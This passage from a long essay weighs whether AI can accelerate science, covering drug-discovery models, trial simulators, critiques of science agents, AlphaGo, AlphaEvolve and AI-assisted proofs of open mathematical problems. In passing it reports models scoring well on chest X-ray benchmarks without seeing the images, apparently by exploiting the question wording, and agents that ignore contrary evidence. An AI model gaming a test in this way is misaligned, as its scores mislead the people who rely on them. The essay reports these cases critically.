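With a poor model (0.1), screening a hundred times as many compounds raises the share from 2.3% to only 3.0%, while a slightly better model doubles it to 4.6% with no extra screening. With a fair model (0.4), the same small improvement still helps more than screening ten times as many compounds, but less than screening a hundred times as many. This is because a very high score from a poor model is mostly luck, so a larger search mainly finds luckier compounds. Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, where each test passes only the top tenth of candidates, a single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened, while three tests with validities of 0.6 find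 one for every 70.

All this is a calculation about an idealized laboratory, and researchers can rarely measure the validity of a real model until its candidates have succeeded or failed in people. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the average model has become worse since 1950. They suggest that good models lead to good treatments, so nobody needs to work on those diseases any more, and the diseases left over have bad models. This seems plausible for Alzheimer's and much of psychiatry, but it is hard to test.

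Scannell contrasts this with the early 1970s, when chemists developing drugs against stomach acid tested some compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid, drug levels and side effects together. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but the chemists learned a great deal from it. Later laboratories usually started by measuring how strongly a compound bound to a single protein, which was quick and cheap, and studied its effects on the rest of the body afterwards. Companies today have less incentive to pay for better models because a firm reveals its drug target when it publishes early trial results, and competitors can then pursue that target without having paid for the model. Some firms avoid this problem by choosing diseases for which human genetics already provides strong evidence. Drug Target Review gives Vertex, Leiden's company, as an example.

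None of this counts against AI in general. The lower rows of the table show that a larger search helps a lot once the model is good, and Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with patient data and use AI to learn more from it. He objects to feeding AI results from bad models, which he says "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Amodei could accept nearly all of this. He expects powerful AI to invent better ways of measuring living things, and a better disease model would be one of those. The two disagree about whether AI can build such models without decades of slow data collection in people, and so far nobody has shown that it can.

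### Can a simulated trial replace a real one?

Since most trials fail, a reliable forecast of their results could save more time and money than a faster way to design molecules. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA sequences to simulate patients who match a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. By October it had been right about five of six, KSL reported. It expected little benefit from del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy that Novartis had hoped would bring in $5 billion a year at its peak, and the trial missed its goal. Its one mistake was about pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which lowers levels of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood but did not prevent major heart attacks and strokes.

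Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six forecasts right about 11% of the time, and a forecaster who is right 70% of the time in the long run would do it 42% of the time. Statistically, five out of six is compatible with any true hit rate from about 36% to more than 99%. Beating chance is also a weak test. A better one would compare the forecasts with those of specialists on the same trials, chosen by someone outside the company.

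More results are due by the end of 2026. BioinvestGPT predicts failure for two Phase III trials of a Biogen lupus drug and for Phase II trials of a Takeda drug in two bowel diseases. Most candidates fail in Phase II, so failure is the safer prediction there. Diana Gallagher of Biogen worries that software trained on the record in lupus, for which regulators have approved only two biologic drugs, could be prone to predict failure whatever the next drug's merits. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

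Even an imperfect simulator could be very useful. Suppose 100 candidates are ready for trials and ten would work. A simulator that passes 80% of the good drugs and rejects 80% of the bad ones would let through eight good and 18 bad. Companies would run 26 programmes instead of 100, and the approval rate would rise from 10% to 31%. They would also discard two good drugs without finding out, because nobody would test the rejects, and the developers would lose the data they need to correct the simulator.

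BioinvestGPT's co-founder said the simulation behind the pelacarsen forecast had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle and so "got the mechanism wrong". A simulation, like a mouse, can mislead researchers wherever it differs from a patient in a way that matters. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which also simulates trials, agrees that testing in people will always be necessary. But he thinks by 2027 to 2029 it will probably be unethical to put patients into a trial that is likely to fail.

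### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish three processes: inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the much slower process of people adopting those products and organizations rearranging their work. Hospitals and factories can therefore stay much the same for years after a sudden advance in methods.

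Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill, and for good reasons. One of their examples is a program that the medical records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it on hospital patients. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. The problem emerged only when the program was used in real hospitals, and hospitals have to gather that kind of experience slowly to do it safely.

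The history of electric power also suggests why useful tools can take so long to produce large gains. Scannell, crediting David Shaywitz, tells Lubroth that American factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors quickly, but at first they used one big motor to drive the old belts and shafts, and productivity hardly changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves "AI-native" have only added AI to their old way of working, and he thinks nobody yet knows what drug research rebuilt around AI would look like.

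Comparisons like these favour the case for slow progress because they start from technologies that spread slowly. Institutions can move fast when they have a strong reason to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers overlapped trial phases normally run one after another and produced doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments took on much of the financial risk. Cases were so common that the trials produced results within months. In the autumn of 2026, American health regulators announced measures to speed up trials, and a federal official told Reuters that the measures could help open a path for predictive AI in clinical development. But governments paid for the pandemic shortcuts for a handful of vaccines against one disease, and Amodei's decade would require something similar for hundreds of drugs at once.

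## The case that present systems lack what discovery requires

If AI proposes only what specialists already expect, even quick, free clinical trials would mostly help drug companies test ordinary ideas faster. Some researchers therefore think the main fault lies in the AI systems themselves. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this case in most detail in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that AI is a useful "co-scientist" when people still choose the problem, run the experiments or interpret the results, but they deny that today's science agents can do all of this alone. They attribute this to how developers train and use the agents, so they think larger models and better software would not fix it. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error in seconds, whereas a test in natural science can take months and someone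 still has to interpret the result.

### Choosing problems by what a computer can measure

An AI system needs a numerical measure to optimize, such as its error on known examples. Researchers who want to use AI therefore look for problems with such a measure and plenty of data. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, which means measuring what is easy to measure and then treating everything else as unimportant. The name refers to the American defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by statistics.

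The running example is the search for a solid material to carry lithium ions in a battery. A program can rank candidates by how well they should conduct ions, but it is harder to score whether a factory could make them in bulk or whether they would stay stable where they touch the electrode. Before the program starts, a person has to decide which of these problems is holding the field back.

As evidence, they cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics studied. Alex Devereson of McKinsey sees a similar pattern in drug development, where he says investment is flowing "to the problems that are easiest to solve" (quoted in Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker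 CEOs aren’t buying It*).

A 4.6% narrowing is small, and AI may not have caused all of it. It is also evidence about how people use AI, so we can learn little from it about what the systems can do. We can't tell from it whether an agent asked to name the most important open problem in battery research would do worse than a grant committee.

### What scientists don't write down

Language models learn science mainly from published text, which leaves a lot out. An experienced chemist knows which reagents vary between suppliers and which published recipes need an unrecorded adjustment. Journals also prefer positive results, so training on more papers would not supply the failures that go unpublished. If several groups have tried a battery material and given up on it without publishing, a model trained on every paper may still rank it as a promising candidate.

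Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on success stories also cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite an experiment by Ding and Li (2025), in which language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them give up an earlier idea. They also cite Daniel Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that the crystallography of the time held to be impossible. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. That may be right, but most crystallographers would have discarded it too. The discovery required only one person to trust the measurement over the textbook, and nobody knows how often a model would do so.

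Some of the missing knowledge is recoverable. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a narrow model on data that included unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, and it chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. This supports the claim that failures matter, but it also suggests a remedy that needs no new kind of AI, since automated laboratories record their failures. Hindustan Times' *AI changing biology but it won’t cure all diseases* describes how robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction conditions suggested by an OpenAI system, which received the results over six rounds. Bisht and colleagues write that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. The OpenAI system did learn from its results, although it was improving a recipe and had no theory to revise.

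### Why a dozen models have much the same ideas

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually give it preference training, in which people compare its answers and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The standard method aims to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescale the results to add up to one. *r* is the answer's score with the raters, and *β* sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour.

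If *β* is 0.2 and raters score a strange idea one point below the familiar ones, training cuts its odds by a factor of e^5, or about 150. An idea that used to appear in one answer out of 50 would then appear in about one out of 7,300. The chance of finding it at least once in a hundred answers would fall from 87% to about 1.4%. Many science agents use a second model to criticize and rank the first one's suggestions, but the second model cannot pick an idea that the first never suggests.

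To look for this loss of variety, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses per paper, one at a time. The researchers then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper averaged 0.72 if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39, so the measure distinguished between different ideas.

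They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. Ten from one model amounted to 2.9, and one from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers amounted to only 6.5. The biology papers gave similar results. A laboratory therefore gets little more variety from consulting several companies' models than from asking one of them repeatedly.

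The experiment does not show that preference training is the cause, because the researchers did not compare any model before and after it. They claim only that their results are consistent with that explanation. They also did not give scientists the same task. The models had to propose a hypothesis based on a gap that the paper itself identified, which would push human readers towards the same few ideas as well. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5 Nano.

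### Test scores and scientific reasoning

A benchmark can fail to measure even the skill it is named for. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Asadi and colleagues in which models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing any X-rays, probably by exploiting patterns in the wording. Most scientific benchmarks also test one prediction at a time, whereas in real research each answer affects the next question. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, the computational biologist Steven Salzberg writes that the makers of AI models of DNA point to test performance, but that nobody has independently verified the predictions and the papers offer no insight into human biology.

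Bad tests don't show whether the systems can reason scientifically. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly in over 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases. The study shares two authors with the paper by Bisht and colleagues, so the two are not independent.

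One result from Bisht and colleagues also weakens their argument. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software built around the model for 1.5%. They conclude that better software won't repair the failures, but the same figures suggest that better models would help, and models have been improving quickly.

### Good students and good questions

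Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, made the argument from his own experience in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. He had always been a top student and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to come up with anything that was not already in the books. He thinks developers are training models to be the same kind of student. Training rewards a model for giving the answer that people already accept, and offers no reward for questioning it. Unless developers change course, Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei had promised.

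Wolf's argument is strongest where people supply or grade the answers. If the reward comes from an experiment, a proof checker or a game, a system can earn it with an answer people didn't expect. But someone still has to decide which experiment or game to reward, and Wolf cares most about that kind of decision.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for CRISPR gene editing, sees a similar limit in her own field. "I'm not seeing chatbots in our own experience innovating," she told Bloomberg in June 2026, adding that biologists will not be able to "simulate our way to an understanding of the human body" (*Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna*, 2026). A month later, she told Bloomberg that AI is an incredible tool for speeding up scientists' work but does not supply the ideas that "come out of left field" (*Jennifer Doudna*, 2026). The physicist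 William Phillips, also a Nobel laureate, doubts that AI will ever discover anything unexpected, though he added "but who knows" (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings).

Doudna's laboratory used AI to design a new DNA-cutting enzyme that same summer. According to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*, her colleague Petr Skopintsev became curious about a Meta model that finds sequences that should fold into a given shape, the reverse of what AlphaFold does. He gave it the shape of TnpB, a small natural enzyme, and required it to keep the known DNA-binding sites. Some of the resulting enzymes worked in human, plant and bacterial cells. Nobody had proposed those proteins before, but the idea of trying the model on TnpB came from Skopintsev.

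### Words and causes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, written soon after Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025, that Nobel-level science takes sound logic, originality and reliable causal reasoning, and that current AI has no firm grasp of any of them. In *f cancer* he adds that beating cancer will take AI that reasons better about chemistry, physics and biology. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly, who stressed the need for human trials, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems, according to *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026).

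Causal reasoning matters in medicine because two things can occur together without one causing the other. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and a system that relied only on this pattern would recommend raising HDL. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised it by about 70%, but the company stopped the main trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. Pfizer's scientists had also found the case for raising HDL convincing, and they learned from a trial that the drug was harmful. This suggests that better causal reasoning would help, but that an experiment would often still be needed.

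Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong foundation because they learn to predict the next word, and text captures only part of how the world behaves. He wants AI to learn "world models", which predict how a situation will change if someone acts on it. In biology, such a model would predict what happens in a cell when a drug blocks a protein, whereas a language model learns what people have written about that protein. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models, so he has a financial interest in this view.

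He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each word has an independent chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 5,000-word answer would have less than a 1% chance of being correct. But the errors are not independent, and a model can correct its mistakes. If the formula described current systems well, they could hardly complete programming tasks that take a person several hours. His point about predicting the effects of actions is harder to answer.

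### What it would take to invent an experiment

A program can already choose an experiment from a list by calculating how much uncertainty each one would remove on average and picking the one that would remove the most. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and an experiment would come out positive 90% of the time if one is true and 10% of the time if the other is. Running it removes, on average, 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty between them. An experiment with the same odds under both hypotheses removes none. Adam chose its yeast experiments in a similar way.

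Somebody has to write the lists of hypotheses and experiments that the calculation needs. The calculation could not have led anyone in 1670 to look for bacteria with a microscope, because nobody had thought of bacteria. King explains that to overcome this limit, a system would have to change the language in which it describes the world and invent concepts that its designers did not supply. Douglas Lenat explored this in the 1970s and 1980s with his programs AM and EURISKO, but King considers the problem still unsolved.

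A system that invents instruments would also need hypotheses that explain its observations, so that it could predict what a new measurement should show. King lists components that an AI Scientist must combine, including simulation, explicit probabilities for competing hypotheses, robotics and machine-readable laboratory protocols. He thinks people remain better at understanding physical objects, at the unwritten side of experimental work, and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Building a new instrument requires the first two abilities, and the third is needed to judge whether it is worth building. King is nevertheless optimistic. He says machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that the main problem now is to integrate them.

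Bisht and colleagues add that an agent needs a lasting record of what it believes and how strongly. When a result contradicts a hypothesis, the agent should lower its confidence in everything that depends on that hypothesis and, if necessary, add one that nobody had listed. Some agents already keep shared notes, but keeping notes does not ensure that they revise their beliefs.

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on this ability, because he expects AI to supply biologists with new techniques. If AI can only choose among existing techniques, it could still speed up a great deal of research, but his argument for a tenfold speedup would lose its main premise.

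### The best replies

Many valuable finds need no new concept. A better drug against a known target could save many lives without changing how anyone thinks about biology, and Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's using only facts already in print. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can help with such work. Even if their argument is right, AI could still help produce a steady supply of new drugs and materials, as long as people keep choosing the problems.

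Much human science is recombination too. Hassabis told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that he expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining fields, with AI helping to find the connections. Bisht and colleagues concede that language models can join two separate literatures, and compare this to Claude Shannon combining probability theory and electrical engineering to found information theory. That concession is large because information theory transformed communications.

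They also accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but reply that AI should be compared with science as a whole. When a scientist makes a mistake, rivals try to repeat the work and criticize it, whereas a second AI model may well share the first one's mistake. This is a fair reason not to let models referee each other, but human scientists can criticize an AI's ideas too.

Critics have also been wrong before about what language models would never do. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that people dismissed early models as "stochastic parrots", yet large AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Could an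 AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says the past year's progress had left him "completely blown away".

This record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something. But the failed predictions were mostly about questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model can choose a good question. They also show that critics' standards have moved, so it is important to state in advance what would prove the present critics wrong.

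### What would refute the position

According to the Hindustan Times column, no AI system can yet decide for itself which questions are worth asking, devise a new kind of experiment to answer one, and judge the importance of the result. People could test this by giving an agent a field and a budget but no problem. To pass, the agent would have to pick a question that specialists considered unpromising, design a measurement they had not thought of, and drop its first hypothesis if the results contradicted it. Other laboratories would then have to confirm the finding and start using it.

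The agent would also have to register every hypothesis before testing it, as Bisht and colleagues recommend, because a system that makes ten thousand guesses will sometimes be right by luck. If it registered a short list of hypotheses and several proved correct, that would be very hard to reconcile with their argument.

An enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 falls short of this standard. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the AI found the system mostly on its own, but that researchers had told some 950 agents to search a DNA database and that Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does.

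To refute Bisht and colleagues, the successful agent would also have to come from scaling up today's methods. If developers had instead trained it on failed experiments and given it a lasting record of its beliefs, Bisht and colleagues could say that their advice had worked. Two smaller tests could give an earlier answer. Researchers could check whether stronger models of the same design revise their beliefs more often when evidence contradicts them. They could also ask scientists to propose hypotheses from the same 102 papers and see whether the scientists' ideas vary more than the models' did.

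## What AI has found in games, algorithms and mathematics

AI has surpassed human experts by the most in games and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost instantly. Even Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their case against science agents. Amodei and his critics disagree about whether such success carries over to medicine, business or politics, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

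Fast checking makes an AI system useful even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a system solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt in a minute, 3,000 attempts take about two days and give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If each check takes a six-month experiment on mice, the same system is nearly useless. Developers can also train a system on the results of the checks, so that later attempts succeed more often.

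### How AlphaGo arrived at move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. Given a position, one network assigned each move a probability and another estimated the chance of winning.

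A tree search then explored possible continuations. At each position it followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average result when the search has tried that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* counts all tries from the position, *n* counts tries of that move, and *c* sets how much to explore. The search started with the moves to which the network gave the highest probability. As tries accumulated, the second term shrank for those moves and grew for neglected ones, so the search eventually tried even unlikely moves. If one led to good results, its *Q* rose and the search returned to it.

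AlphaGo's developers first trained it on human games and then let it improve through self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and self-play alone. After each batch of games, training brings the network's initial move choices closer to the moves selected by the search, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better examples for training the network.

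Move 37 of the second game against Lee is the most famous product of this method. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, as saying that players learn from childhood to play this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The network trained on human games estimated the chance of a person playing it at about one in 10,000. With *c* at 5, the exploration bonus for such a move grows from 0.05 after 10,000 tries to 0.16 after 100,000, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1, so a long enough search will test it.

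AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says players now regard the idea as reasonable. He also says that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, played itself for 40 days and rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study and which a system that could only recombine human games would not have found.

Programs that outplay the best humans can still have weaknesses that an amateur can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling a group of its stones. Researchers had discovered this tactic by training another program to look for flaws in KataGo's play.

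### What players learned

Professional Go players began to make significantly better moves after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports this from an analysis of more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. After AlphaGo's victory, players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

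This study used a Go program to score players, so a player who memorized the openings a program plays most often would score well without understanding them. But such programs beat every human player, which makes their scores a fair standard for Go, and hardly any other profession has such a standard.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025) describes an attempt to extract what AlphaZero had learned about chess and teach it to people. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these patterns, along with parts of AlphaZero's search. All four did better on test positions afterwards.

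Only four players took part, and they were compared with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain part of the gain. The result still suggests that at least some of what a machine finds can be put into a form experts can use, though mathematicians learned in 2026 that this isn't guaranteed.

### How AlphaEvolve improved on a method from 1969

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes the search as a loop. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, uses language models to propose changes, runs the changed programs and scores the results. The best candidates become the starting point for the next round. The language models do not change, so all progress on a problem accumulates in the programs.

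The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The textbook method uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. Because a 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, his method can be applied twice, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48.

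AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by evolving a program that searched for such recipes. Programs scored higher when their recipes needed fewer multiplications. A recipe can be checked with algebra alone, by expanding all 48 products, combining them as the recipe specifies, and seeing whether the 16 entries are correct.

One multiplication in 49 is a small saving, but it grows with larger matrices, because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, it needs 48^6 multiplications where Strassen's needs 49^6, or about 12% fewer. Mathematicians already had methods that use 46 multiplications for the 4 by 4 case, but these don't work on blocks because they require *a* × *b* to equal *b* × *a*. The new method has little practical use so far, and mathematicians know others that are faster in theory for enormous matrices. It still counts as a beyond-expert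 result because specialists had tried to beat 49 for more than half a century.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices used complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) built on it about a month later with a version that doesn't need them. AlphaEvolve's developers also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. They reported that it matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

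### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. The British mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, which has become an informal testing ground for AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who marks a problem "open" when he has seen no solution, replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he did not know about. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, much like the one that led Swanson to fish oil, but had not proved anything new.

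Genuine solutions followed within months. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a plane. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Doudna and Wolf doubt that language models come up with ideas people don't expect. The disproof is good evidence against the broadest form of that claim, because specialists had long believed the conjecture.

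Successes like this are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model failed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI announced ten further results in August but did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* reports a low success rate, with its best system solving nine of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

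*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a harder test set up by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their difficulty and importance. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including two from Anthropic, solved none.

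In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, however big the set. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts. The attempts on all the problems cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved.

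The Lean requirement makes this test stricter than ordinary mathematics. The argument about unit distances took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the English version could cite. A model might find a proof but run out of money before finishing the translation into Lean. The record also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

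### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, written largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI chose to publish for about 9% of the problems.

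About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematics manuscripts have a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Errors turned up within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 others.

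Nobody yet knows how many of the unchecked proofs are wrong. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. An earlier test gives reason for caution, though it involved an older model. In February OpenAI attempted ten research problems whose authors had not yet published their solutions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged at least five attempts likely correct, and that OpenAI had been confident in one that was wrong.

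Importance is harder to check than correctness. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Others had trouble reading the manuscripts at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin".

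Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, Infobae reports. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, this would be some of the first evidence on whether AI can choose its own problems, the ability critics think it most clearly lacks. To judge how well the model chose, mathematicians would need the full list of problems, including the thousands it failed to solve. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish that list.

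### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announces a proof that a smooth flow can blow up.

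About 10,000 copies of a model worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct. But it is 166 dense pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that for now it "doesn't teach us much" (NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026)).

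It is also unclear how much of this experts had missed. Martin Hairer, a leading specialist, said everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven problems to be solved. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. The two men alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Whether or not the allegation is true, the case is stronger evidence that AI can work quickly than that it can produce original ideas.

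The next claim came from Alpöge himself, who on 20 November released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from a well-understood series, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand.

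The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how Lean users checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, not a similar-looking one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then verified the steps. Anthropic had a strong reason to want a success because it listed its shares that same week, but accepting these checks doesn't require trusting the company.

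Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the result. He had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof holds, Claude's contribution would again be mainly speed, since specialists with the usual tools reached the same result at about the same time.

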